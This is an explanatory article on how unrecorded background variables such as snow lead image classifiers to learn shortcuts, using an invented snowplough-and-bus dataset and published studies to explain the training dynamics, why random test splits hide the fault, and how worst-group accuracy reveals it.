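# How unrecorded background variables such as snow mislead image classifiers, and how to detect it

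## What is an unmeasured background variable, and when does it confound a classifier?

An image classifier is a computer model that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a class, such as "bus" or "snowplough". Its makers collect pictures, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. They keep some labelled pictures out of training and afterwards count how many of these test images the model classifies correctly.

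Labels don't explain why an image belongs to a class, so a model's decision rule can include anything in the pixels that helps to predict the label. For a snowplough, that could be the white ground as well as the blade. Snow is a background variable, meaning a property of the scene, or of how somebody took the picture, that does not define the class. A snowplough in a yard in July is still a snowplough. A background variable is unmeasured if it appears in neither the labels nor the metadata (the notes on date, place and camera that come with an image file). Snow can therefore be unmeasured even when it fills half the frame.

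### An invented dataset

Suppose a county wants a classifier that tells its snowploughs from its buses, and someone gathers 1,000 photographs. This is an invented example with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Snow in the picture | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowploughs | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Buses | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The people who train the classifier have only the last column, which looks reassuring because the two classes are the same size. Snow is visible in the pictures, but nobody recorded which pictures contain it.

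Of the 500 snowy pictures, 475 (95%) show snowploughs, and the same share of the bare-ground pictures show buses. A rule that used only the ground would therefore classify 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly. The white texture of the snow is the cue, the pattern in the pixels that a classifier can use. Its association with snowploughs is a spurious correlation if it holds in the collected photographs but need not hold where the county will use the classifier. A decision rule that relies on this association is a shortcut.

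Each of the four inner cells of the table is a group, meaning all the images that share a class and a value of the background variable. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) defines groups the same way, and assumes that an image's foreground determines its class and its background determines the other attribute. The invented example nearly fits that assumption, but snow also settles on roofs and bonnets.

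### Which variable is the confounder?

A causal graph is a drawing in which an arrow from A to B means that a change in A would change B. In the graph for the invented county, one arrow runs from place and season to the snow on the ground. Another runs from them to the vehicle in front of the camera, because a mountain road in January has ploughs on it and a town street in June has buses. Snow and vehicle each have an arrow to the pixels, and the vehicle determines the label. No arrow joins snow and vehicle, but they are correlated because both depend on place and season. If the snow under a plough were cleared, the vehicle would still be a plough, but the shortcut rule would classify it as a bus.

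Statisticians reserve the word "confounder" for a common cause of this kind. A heat wave raises both ice-cream sales and the number of drownings, and the two figures then rise together although neither affects the other. By that standard the confounder in the county is place and season, and snow is only one of its effects. (One can quarrel with the graph. Heavy snowfall itself brings ploughs out of the depot, which adds an arrow from snow to vehicle. Snow is then a common cause of the label and the pixels, and deserves the name in the strict sense too.)

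Machine-learning papers use "confounder" more loosely, for almost any cue that misleads a model. In this sense, a confounder is a variable other than the class that affects the picture and is associated with the class in the training data. This definition is good enough for finding faults, because the training procedure uses only pictures and labels, and neither shows what causes what. The strict sense helps in guessing when the association will break, which in the county's case is whenever the place or season changes.

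The association does not need a common cause. If ploughs and buses in a second county stood in snow equally often, a picture editor who likes ploughs throwing up white spray and buses in sunshine could still produce exactly the table above. The association would then come from the choice of pictures, since snow and vehicle type are unrelated on that county's roads.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the writer Gwern on true and false stories about such failures, includes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's account of a similar case. His student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. The specimens came in boxes sorted by class, so the students photographed one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the work schedule alone linked those patterns to the classes. The classifier did surprisingly well, but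 a heat map of the pixels behind its predictions showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". Photographing the specimens in random order would have spread each day's bubbles across all 54 classes.

### When the cue does harm

A confounder in the data becomes a fault in the classifier only when the classifier learns to use it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) examined this in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It calls a feature spurious if the feature merely occurs with a class but the classifier has learned it as part of that class. A spurious feature is harmful if it can trigger the class by itself when the object is absent, as when the classifier labels a bird feeder with no bird "hummingbird". The study also describes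 pairs of classes that share a feature found more often in one of them. The classifier then predicts that class even when the object from the other class is in plain view.

In the county example, the bird-feeder fault would be labelling an empty snowy road "snowplough", and the shared-feature fault would be giving that label to a bus in snow. Mislabelling the bus is the more serious mistake, and only 25 of the 1,000 training pictures are direct evidence against it.

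*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog breeds against different backgrounds, uses the same definitions and adds that people rely on context too, which seems right. If buses never ran in snow where the county used its classifier, snow would be reliable evidence that a vehicle wasn't a bus, and the shortcut would cause few errors. It would cause more if the proportions changed, say because the county opened a bus line to a ski resort. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends as much on where the classifier is used as on the dataset, so the training pictures alone aren't enough to identify one.

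*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) estimated how often such cues cause errors on ordinary photographs. It collected 1,019 pairs of classes that often occur together, and counted an error as spurious when the wrong prediction and a correct label for the picture formed one of these pairs. For example, a model predicted "ski" for a picture that showed a ski mask and the Alps but no skis. By this count, spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the errors that the best models of the time made on man-made objects. The figure is rough because the method infers the cause of an error from co-occurrence, without changing the picture to check.

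Misleading cues can also come from sources other than the background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) sorted 124 spurious correlations that mislead large vision-language models, which process both images and text. One category was background context, as when a model assumes that a person near a lake is wet. Others included things that usually appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, and cases where whatever dominates the scene determines the answer. Snow is the easiest case to think about, but a snowplough classifier could also go wrong in these other ways, for instance by relying on orange warning lights.

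### Unmeasured but visible, hard to see, or absent from the pixels

Snow is unmeasured only because nobody thought to check for it. Thinking of it is the hard part, since anyone who did could go through the county's 1,000 photographs and fill in the missing columns of the table in an afternoon.

Differences between cameras are harder to label. Suppose the bus company took all the bus pictures with a lens that blurs them very slightly, and the roads department used a sharper one for the ploughs. A classifier can use the blur because it is in the pixels, but a person looking through the photographs may not notice it and so could not label it. Researchers have reported similar problems with medical images, where a classifier can rely on marks of the hospital or the scanner instead of signs of the disease. In an experiment published in 2011 and summarised by Gwern, Torralba and Efros trained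 a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to guess which of several standard datasets a picture came from, and it did better than chance. The collections differed in what they showed as well as in camera and processing, so the result is not only about marks that people can't see. The differences also affected accuracy, as a car recogniser that scored 57% on ImageNet's cars scored 36% on those of another collection.

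Some variables leave no trace in the picture. A classifier computes its answer from the pixels, so if the pictures within each class are statistically the same whatever the variable's value, the classifier cannot exploit it. Such a variable can still do damage through the labels. Suppose two clerks divided the county's photographs at random between them, and one of them labelled every plough without its blade as a bus. The pictures don't show which clerk handled them, but the wrong labels enter both the training and test sets, so a classifier that repeats the clerk's error is scored as correct on the mislabelled test images. Selection can also do damage without leaving a trace. If a private contractor forbids photography, the contractor's ploughs never enter the dataset, and examining the remaining pictures cannot recover them.

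This limits every method that works only from pixels and predictions. Such a method may find the snow and, with luck, the blur, but finding the clerk requires asking how the dataset was made.

### Tanks and a horse

In the story that people in the field tell most often about an unmeasured variable, researchers for an army, usually the American one, train a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It works perfectly, even on pictures they had kept back. Then it fails on new ones, and someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

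Gwern collected versions of this story going back to 1992 and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions disagree about the decade, the number of photographs, whether the tanks were Soviet, American or plywood, and whether the cue was cloud, shadow, time of day or an accident in developing the film. In some versions, the tank photographs are the sunny ones. Those that cite a source cite another retelling, and the citations tend to lead back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who helped to establish the story in print in 1992.

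The legend probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk on tank recognition in Los Angeles about half a century earlier and suggesting at the end that the system had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall were working on tank recognition at Philco-Ford at the time, and the Army valued their work enough to classify the final reports. Their group's preparatory research used a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the legend's explanation fits it poorly. Gwern conjectures, plausibly, that Fredkin was listening to Kanal and Randall.

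The essay goes further and argues that the legend exaggerates the danger. Modern training usually evens out brightness, alters the training pictures at random so that incidental properties become less reliable, and often starts from a network already trained on a large and varied collection. These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would rely on overall brightness, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would rely on snow, which has texture and position and survives most of those alterations.

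Researchers also call a shortcut a Clever Hans strategy, after the other standard story, which is true. Hans was a horse in Germany who, in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to small changes of posture as his taps neared the right number, which his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, did not know he was making. Hans scored very well as long as every questioner knew the answer and stood where he could see them. Pfungst broke the link between the cue and the answer to see whether Hans could still perform, a method that machine-learning researchers now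 call a stress test.

### Has snow ever fooled a real vehicle recogniser?

The county's dataset is a hypothetical example, since nobody appears to have documented such a case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a real and well-known classifier that called a husky a wolf when there was snow behind it, but that fault was built in on purpose.

The book *Rebooting AI* prints a picture much like the invented example, of a school bus in an unusual position that a classifier took for a snowplough. The picture comes from a study of pose, *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which turned 3D models of 30 objects, most of them vehicles, at random in front of a plain background. For the median object, an ImageNet classifier of the time got only 3.09% of the poses right. The wrong answers ranged over 990 of the 1,000 possible labels, and the median object drew 240 different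 wrong labels with high confidence, so one bus labelled "snowplough" is weak evidence that snow was involved. Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs of misclassified objects, including a school bus on its side, but they did not test whether the surroundings contributed.

The best evidence that backgrounds can mislead a vehicle classifier comes from Roder and Schweighofer, who made synthetic pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Each type of vehicle appeared in two settings during training, and they swapped the settings for the test. After ordinary training, the classifier got 37.9% of the test images right, compared with about 25% for guessing. On the combination of vehicle and setting where it did worst, it got 9.5%. The vehicles themselves were recognisable, since accuracy rose to 95.3% overall and 87.2% on the worst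 combination when Roder and Schweighofer pasted the vehicles on to other backgrounds during training.

This is a harsher test than the county's dataset would be, because the training pictures contained no exceptions like the 25 buses in snow. But the classifier started from a network already trained on other images, which is one of the safeguards in Gwern's argument. Another of those safeguards, randomly altering the training pictures more heavily, made the results worse, and the classifier got only 11.8% of pictures right overall and 2.1% in the worst group.

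## How does training lead a classifier to use the background?

Engineers train most image classifiers by empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the parameters (the model's internal numbers) that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. A loss is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer. The usual one for classifiers is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is 0 when the model is certain and right, 0.69 when it gives the right label 50%, and 3.00 when it gives the right label only 5%. For n pictures, training looks for the parameters that minimise

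average loss = (1/n) × (−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ).

This formula does not distinguish the vehicle from the weather, so if using the snow lowers the average as much as using the blade does, training rewards both equally. An average also gives large groups more influence than small ones, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) notes. In the invented county, the 950 pictures that follow the association between snow and ploughs outweigh the 50 exceptions.

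### The best answer for the training pictures

Suppose the classifier can read two cues in the invented dataset. One is snow. The other is the vehicle's shape, which points to the right class in 90% of pictures and to the wrong one in the rest, perhaps because the blade is out of frame. Suppose also that the shape cue fails equally often with and without snow, so that the cues are independent given the class. Each cue then multiplies the odds of "snowplough" against "bus", and the logarithms of the odds add up. For a bus in snow whose shape looks like a bus, the sum is:

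| Evidence | Odds, plough to bus | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each class | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Snow (95% of ploughs, 5% of buses) | 19 to 1 | +2.94 |
| Shape looks like a bus | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| Together | 19 to 9 | +0.75 |

Odds of 19 to 9 mean a 68% probability that the vehicle is a snowplough. Counting gives the same figure. Of the 475 ploughs in snow, about 47.5 look like buses, and of the 25 buses in snow, about 22.5 do, so ploughs make up 68% of the snowy pictures with a bus-like shape. The classifier is wrong about the bus, but it weighed the two cues correctly, and nobody with only those cues could give a better answer for pictures drawn from this mix.

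Snow counts for more than shape (2.94 against 2.20), so the classifier labels every picture by whether it contains snow, and shape only changes the confidence. It labels all 25 buses in snow as ploughs. The average loss is 0.33 for a classifier that uses shape alone, 0.20 for one that uses snow alone and 0.12 for one that uses both, so training to reduce the loss leads the classifier to learn the shape while still using the snow.

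The snow matters less when the shape cue is more accurate. If the shape cue were right 99% of the time, the odds that the same bus was a snowplough would be 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%, and if it were always right, the snow would add nothing. Snowploughs are not hard to recognise in a clear photograph, so on this reasoning a classifier trained on clear photographs should hardly use the snow. Networks often rely on background cues like this anyway, and the reason must lie in how they learn.

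### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to learn the simplest rule that predicts the labels, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. They made pictures with a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph underneath. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard networks learned the digit and ignored the photograph. Swapping the photographs at random barely changed their outputs, but swapping the digits scrambled them. One of the four networks reached 95.4% when it had to classify the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult.

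In another experiment, closer to the county example, Shah and colleagues used artificial data in which the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature got every test example right, but those trained with it got only about 95% right, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that feature. Trying many different training settings did not help.

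Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations of networks favouring simple features use partly synthetic pictures, because nobody has a general definition of a "feature" in ordinary ones. They supplied a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks, it is still only a plausible guess that snow is simpler than a snowplough in the sense that affects what the network learns.

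Training leads a classifier to use the background partly because learning the snow weakens the push to learn the shape. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With the loss −ln p, each picture pushes on the model's log-odds with a force of 1 − p. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every picture in the county, so each push is also about 0.5. Once the classifier has learned the snow, the push is 0.05 from each of the 950 typical pictures and 0.95 from each of the 50 exceptions, an average of 0.095. The push towards learning the shape is then about a fifth of what it was, and half of it comes from the 50 exceptions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this explanation in general terms and proposes a remedy. After each round of training, its method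 blocks further changes along the directions that the network already uses most. In a difficult test, this was enough to make networks learn complex features.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for the early stage of training in a simplified model. The network learns the spurious feature faster than the real one if the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the real feature's strength. Here α measures how regularly the spurious feature appears with its class. If α is 0.95, as in the county, the multiplier is 0.9, so snow needs to be only about 11% stronger than the vehicle, which it could easily be when it fills half the frame.

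LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small network throughout training. The correct label depended on whether two inputs differed, so neither predicted it alone. A third input, the shortcut, agreed with the label in all but a small share of examples. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that this suppresses learning of the real rule. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the correlation and to 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data for the network to have learned the real rule if the shortcut were absent. But the proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs increases, so it does not cover a constant share such as 5%. For that case, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests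 that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a network as a learner that looks for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to specify the labels once the rule is known. In the county, the snow rule leaves 0.286 bits per picture to specify, or 286 bits for 1,000 pictures. A perfect shape rule leaves none, so it gives a shorter description only if it takes fewer than 286 extra bits to state, which is very little for a rule about the look of a vehicle. With 100,000 pictures, the limit would be 28,600 bits. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours, and the networks moved from colour to shape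 as the training set grew, much as the theory predicts. The number of bits needed to state a rule depends on what the learner already has, so a network that has learned to recognise wheels and blades from other photographs should need fewer pictures to switch from snow to shape.

### Geometric and statistical skews

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes tasks in which the object predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the background matches the label only most of the time. Linear classifiers trained on these tasks still used the background, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. The paper attributes their use of the background to two kinds of imbalance, or skew, in the training data.

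The geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. Gradient descent on a linear model approaches this classifier if training goes on long enough. Of all the classifiers that get every training example right by a fixed margin, it has the smallest weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to reach that margin from the object alone grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases. A classifier that also uses the background can therefore have smaller weights. In the county, some weight on the snow would handle the 950 typical pictures, and the classifier would have to fit the shape closely only for the 50 exceptions.

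Their theorem bounds the weight that this compromise puts on the background. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions from the object alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the pictures that way. The background's weight then lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background changes the score by twice the weight, or at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that was classified correctly by a margin of 1. As the groups become more equal, r approaches 1 and the upper bound falls to zero.

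The statistical skew arises because training stops before later steps have fully corrected the effect of the first ones. Early on, all the examples have about the same loss, so the first steps push the weight on the background in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is now the share of examples that follow the correlation. For the county, that is 0.9 of the largest possible push. Later steps can correct this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. After t steps, the background's contribution relative to the object's shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The upper bound on the remaining relative contribution is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which for the county is ln 19, the same 2.94 that snow contributed to the log-odds.

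To separate the two effects, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced set of pictures and duplicated those that followed the correlation until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new points for a boundary to separate, so the geometry stayed the same. The networks still relied more on the added cue, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. Near-identical frames from one plough's dashboard camera would presumably have the same effect on the county's classifier.

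Training settings also affect how much a classifier relies on the background. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) examined networks trained on coloured digits at large learning rates. When a neuron grew more dependent on colour, a single large update could reset it, presumably because the network had just misclassified some digits that lacked the usual colour for their class.

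### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can fit every training picture, including all 50 exceptions in the county, without learning to recognize the vehicles. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this kind of failure in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which most blond people are women, and Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They weighted the pictures so that every group, such as waterbirds over land, counted equally in training.

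On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new pictures in the group where it did worst. Wider networks made no errors on the training pictures but misclassified more than 60% of new pictures of blond men, though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training picture. The large models had fitted the exceptions using details that didn't help with other pictures, which Sagawa and colleagues informally call memorising.

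Their explanation is that large models favour whichever solution requires the least memorising. In the county, a network that uses snow has 50 pictures left to memorise, whereas one that uses the 90% shape cue has 100. The shape would have to be misleading in fewer than 50 pictures to be the cheaper choice. Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples fitted this account. Larger models did worse on the exceptions only when the exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was less noisy than the real one. When the groups were equal, larger models did better. (The harm from size appeared in models trained with the extra weighting. Ordinary training did badly on the worst group whatever the size.)

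Discarding most of the training data worked surprisingly well. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the pictures. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The county could do the same by keeping 25 pictures from each cell of its table, but someone would first have to record which pictures contain snow.

Two later studies looked for the memorising inside the network. *FairDropout* (2025) found on CelebA that switching off a few neurons was enough to change the prediction for a picture from a minority group, with little effect on the rest of the group. The network seems to have memorised such pictures individually. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), disturbing a small share of the neurons greatly reduced accuracy on the minority groups but hardly affected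 the majority.

Delzer and Bender (2026) conclude in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a few exceptions do not prevent a shortcut, because a network can easily overfit them. Exceptions can still make a network much more accurate on its worst group. Roder and Schweighofer trained a network on Waterbirds with and without the exceptions, which were 240 of the 4,795 pictures, the same 5% as in the county. The network classified 74.9% of its worst group correctly with the exceptions and 33.4% without them. Like their vehicle classifier, this network had already been trained on other images, which may have made the birds themselves easier to learn.

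### Skis without a skier

Most of these experiments use pictures assembled to contain a shortcut. But in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary photographs from COCO-Stuff, a collection with labels for many objects in each picture. Skis appear with a person in 2,209 of its pictures and without one in 29.

For each object, Singh and colleagues looked for the companion, another object often in the same picture, that most raised the probability a trained classifier gave to the first object. For skis and a person, they divided the average probability of "skis" in pictures of skis with a person by the average in pictures of skis without one. They did the same for other frequent companions. For the 20 objects with the highest ratios, they measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when the classifier ranks pictures with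 the object above pictures without it. The score was 66.2 when the companion was present and 24.5 when it was absent.

Only part of that gap comes from the missing companion. Singh and colleagues picked the 20 worst cases, and objects that appear alone also tend to look different, as with skateboards, which appear from more varied angles when they have no rider. The pattern itself seems reliable. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a replication, found gaps of similar size for attributes of animals. The score for "white" was 86.3 when its usual companion attribute was present and 27.5 when it was absent, compared with 85.8 and 24.8 in the original.

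### When is context legitimate evidence?

Relying on context can be sensible. A small white shape on open water probably is a boat, and context helps most when the object is half hidden or blurred. Singh and colleagues accept this, and one of their tests supports it. When they removed every training picture in which an object appeared with its companion, the score without the companion rose only from 24.5 to 28.4, while the score with it fell from 66.2 to 28.7. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression models, relying less on a spurious feature trades off against predicting well on data like the training data. The 68% for the bus in snow also reflects sensible use of context, since it is the correct probability for the county's photographs.

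The classifier's answer stops being correct when the proportions change. If the share of buses that stand in snow rose from 5% to more than about 10.6%, snow would favour "snowplough" by less than 9 to 1, and the shape cue should prevail. If half the buses ran in snow, the right probability of "snowplough" for the same picture would be 17%, but the trained classifier would still give 68%. Whoever collected the pictures also chose equal numbers of buses and ploughs. If the county's cameras recorded nine buses for every plough, the right probability would be 19%, even with only 5% of buses in snow.

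When a vehicle is in plain view and its shape is a reliable cue, the snow adds almost no information, so a classifier that calls a clearly visible bus a snowplough has failed to learn what buses look like. Singh and colleagues built a similar distinction into a training method. It reserves half of the network's final features for objects that appear without their usual companion and lets the classifier use all the features when the companion is present. On COCO-Stuff, the method improved the score without the companion to 28.8 and barely lowered the score with it, which was 66.0. The replication casts some doubt on the method, at least for animal attributes. For long legs on animals without the companion attribute "domestic", the score rose from 18.5 to 29.1 in the original study but fell from 12.0 to 9.4 in the replication.

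More data from the same places may not fix the problem and could bring it back in another form. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, a learner with moderate amounts of data can come to rely on the object because the finer clues in the background are too hard to learn. With still more data, those clues become learnable, and the learner starts to use them to infer where a picture was taken and which associations hold there. The county's classifier would then distinguish the mountain road from the town street and give snow a different weight on each. It would do very well on the county's own roads but could fail in the next county.

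## Why does a good test score not reveal it?

Engineers usually choose the test pictures by a random split, which means shuffling all the labelled pictures and keeping some back. A classifier that has only memorised its training pictures does badly on the test pictures, but one that relies on snow can still do well, because snow appears with each kind of vehicle about as often in the test set as in the training set.

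Suppose the county sets aside 200 of its 1,000 photographs for testing. On average, the test set will contain 95 ploughs in snow, 95 buses on bare ground, 5 ploughs on bare ground and 5 buses in snow. The table compares a rule that uses only the snow with a rule that uses only the vehicle's shape. The shape rule is right for 90% of the pictures in every group.

| Group | Test pictures | Snow rule | Shape rule |
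|---|---|---|---|
| Snowploughs in snow | 95 | 100% | 90% |
| Snowploughs without snow | 5 | 0% | 90% |
| Buses in snow | 5 | 0% | 90% |
| Buses without snow | 95 | 100% | 90% |
| Whole test set | 200 | 95% | 90% |
| New test set, snow independent of vehicle type | 200 | 50% | 90% |

Anyone who chose between the rules by test accuracy would pick the snow rule, and a bigger test set from the same collection would make that choice more certain. Combining the cues doesn't help, because the classifier in the previous section that weighed snow and shape correctly still labels every picture by the snow. It therefore also scores 95% and gets the same ten pictures wrong.

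The snow rule's accuracy is the share of pictures in which snow goes with ploughs and bare ground with buses. That share is 95% in the county's collection, 50% where snow is equally common with both vehicles, and 5% where the association is reversed. The shape rule scores 90% in all three places. The snow rule therefore scores higher than the shape rule whenever the share is above 90%, and the test set does not show what the share will be elsewhere.

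### Does the better score usually carry over?

Real classifiers may not behave like these two rules. Several large studies found that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar pictures also tend to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones. If that always held, the test score would still be a good way to choose between classifiers, even if every classifier were less accurate in use.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher accuracy on familiar images does not always come with higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and varied the random seed and the length of training. Among versions of the same network, those with higher accuracy on familiar images often had lower accuracy on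 unfamiliar ones. They found the same inverse pattern, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. In Waterbirds, one of the four, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on unfamiliar images peaked at different stages of training.

They also explained why earlier studies had missed the pattern. When they plotted only the ordinary networks trained for a fixed time, all together, the pattern disappeared from their own data. Earlier studies had mostly compared models this way, often on data that differed only mildly from the training data. So a higher test score is often a good sign, but it is least reliable when a background cue that accompanied one class in training appears with another.

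Some algorithms try to predict a classifier's accuracy on new pictures before anyone has labelled them. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such algorithms, found that they fail when the groups come from a strong spurious correlation. They did not fail when the researchers made predictions within one class at a time, where there is no association between class and background.

### Five buses in snow

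The county's test set contains only a few pictures that would expose the snow rule. Suppose someone picks out the five buses in snow and finds that the classifier got them all wrong. If its true accuracy on such buses is p, the chance of five errors is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 2.5% until p reaches about 52%. The 95% confidence interval for p therefore runs from 0% to 52%. If the classifier had got all five right, the interval would run from 48% to 100%.

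To bring the upper limit down to 10%, the county would need 36 pictures of buses in snow, all misclassified. A random test set would need about 1,440 pictures to include that many, more than the whole collection. A random split puts five buses in snow in the test set on average, but about one split in ten would put in two or fewer.

Choosing a model by its performance on a small group is also risky. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning a model's settings for the worst-performing group with tuning them for the overall loss. Tuning for the worst group improved that group's performance with 26,000 training examples, but with 260 it was unreliable and sometimes made that group's performance worse, because the settings were fitted to noise. In Delzer and Bender's study, one group had only two validation pictures, so a model could get both right by chance.

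### Worst-group accuracy

A better measure than the average is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. *NeuronTune* (2025) writes it as

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of Acc(f, D_g),

where f is the classifier and D_g contains the test pictures in group g. In the county, it is 0% for the snow rule and 90% for the shape rule, which reverses the ranking by average accuracy.

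Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset to study this kind of failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. Exceptions make up 5% of the training set, as they do in the county's, and the smallest group, waterbirds over land, contains only 56 of the 4,795 pictures. Misclassifying all 56 would lower a classifier's average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

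In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird over each background, because the training proportions would have left too few exceptions to measure. To calculate average accuracy, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so the average is roughly what a random split would have given.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
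| Ordinary, 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary, best settings found | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO, best settings found | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss, so it needs a group label for every training picture. The network trained this way had almost the same average accuracy as the network trained for one pass, but their accuracies on their worst groups differed by 85 points. Someone choosing by average accuracy alone would have picked the network trained for 300 passes, which misclassified 40% of its worst group.

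The problem also occurs in pictures that weren't pasted together. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a classifier trained in the ordinary way averaged 94.8% accuracy but reached only 41.1% on the group where it did worst.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing which test pictures contain snow, but the county recorded only the vehicles. The only groups it can form from its labels are the two classes, so worst-group accuracy becomes worst-class accuracy. This is 95% for the snow rule and 90% for the shape rule, so the snow rule again scores higher.

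Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) nevertheless found in *Change is Hard* that worst-class accuracy was surprisingly effective for choosing models. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets. At least on Waterbirds, though, the result probably depends a lot on the validation set, the pictures held back for choosing between models. Sagawa and colleagues had made the pictures themselves, so they could balance the backgrounds in that set too. A rule that used only the background would therefore score 50% on each class and look bad. They warned that in a typical application the validation set might be split at random from the training data, and would then be just as skewed.

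The same caution applies to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Its method reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with group labels for the validation pictures and 89.3% without them. The small difference suggests that group labels hardly matter, provided that the validation set is representative of the test set. In the county, the validation set would be representative of the test set but not of the conditions in which the classifier is used.

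Published comparisons often use group labels even for methods that are supposed to work without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) discloses that it chose the final version of every model it compared by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) included a test with no group labels in training or validation, and chose models by worst-class accuracy. In that test, some methods designed to protect small groups did substantially worse than ordinary training.

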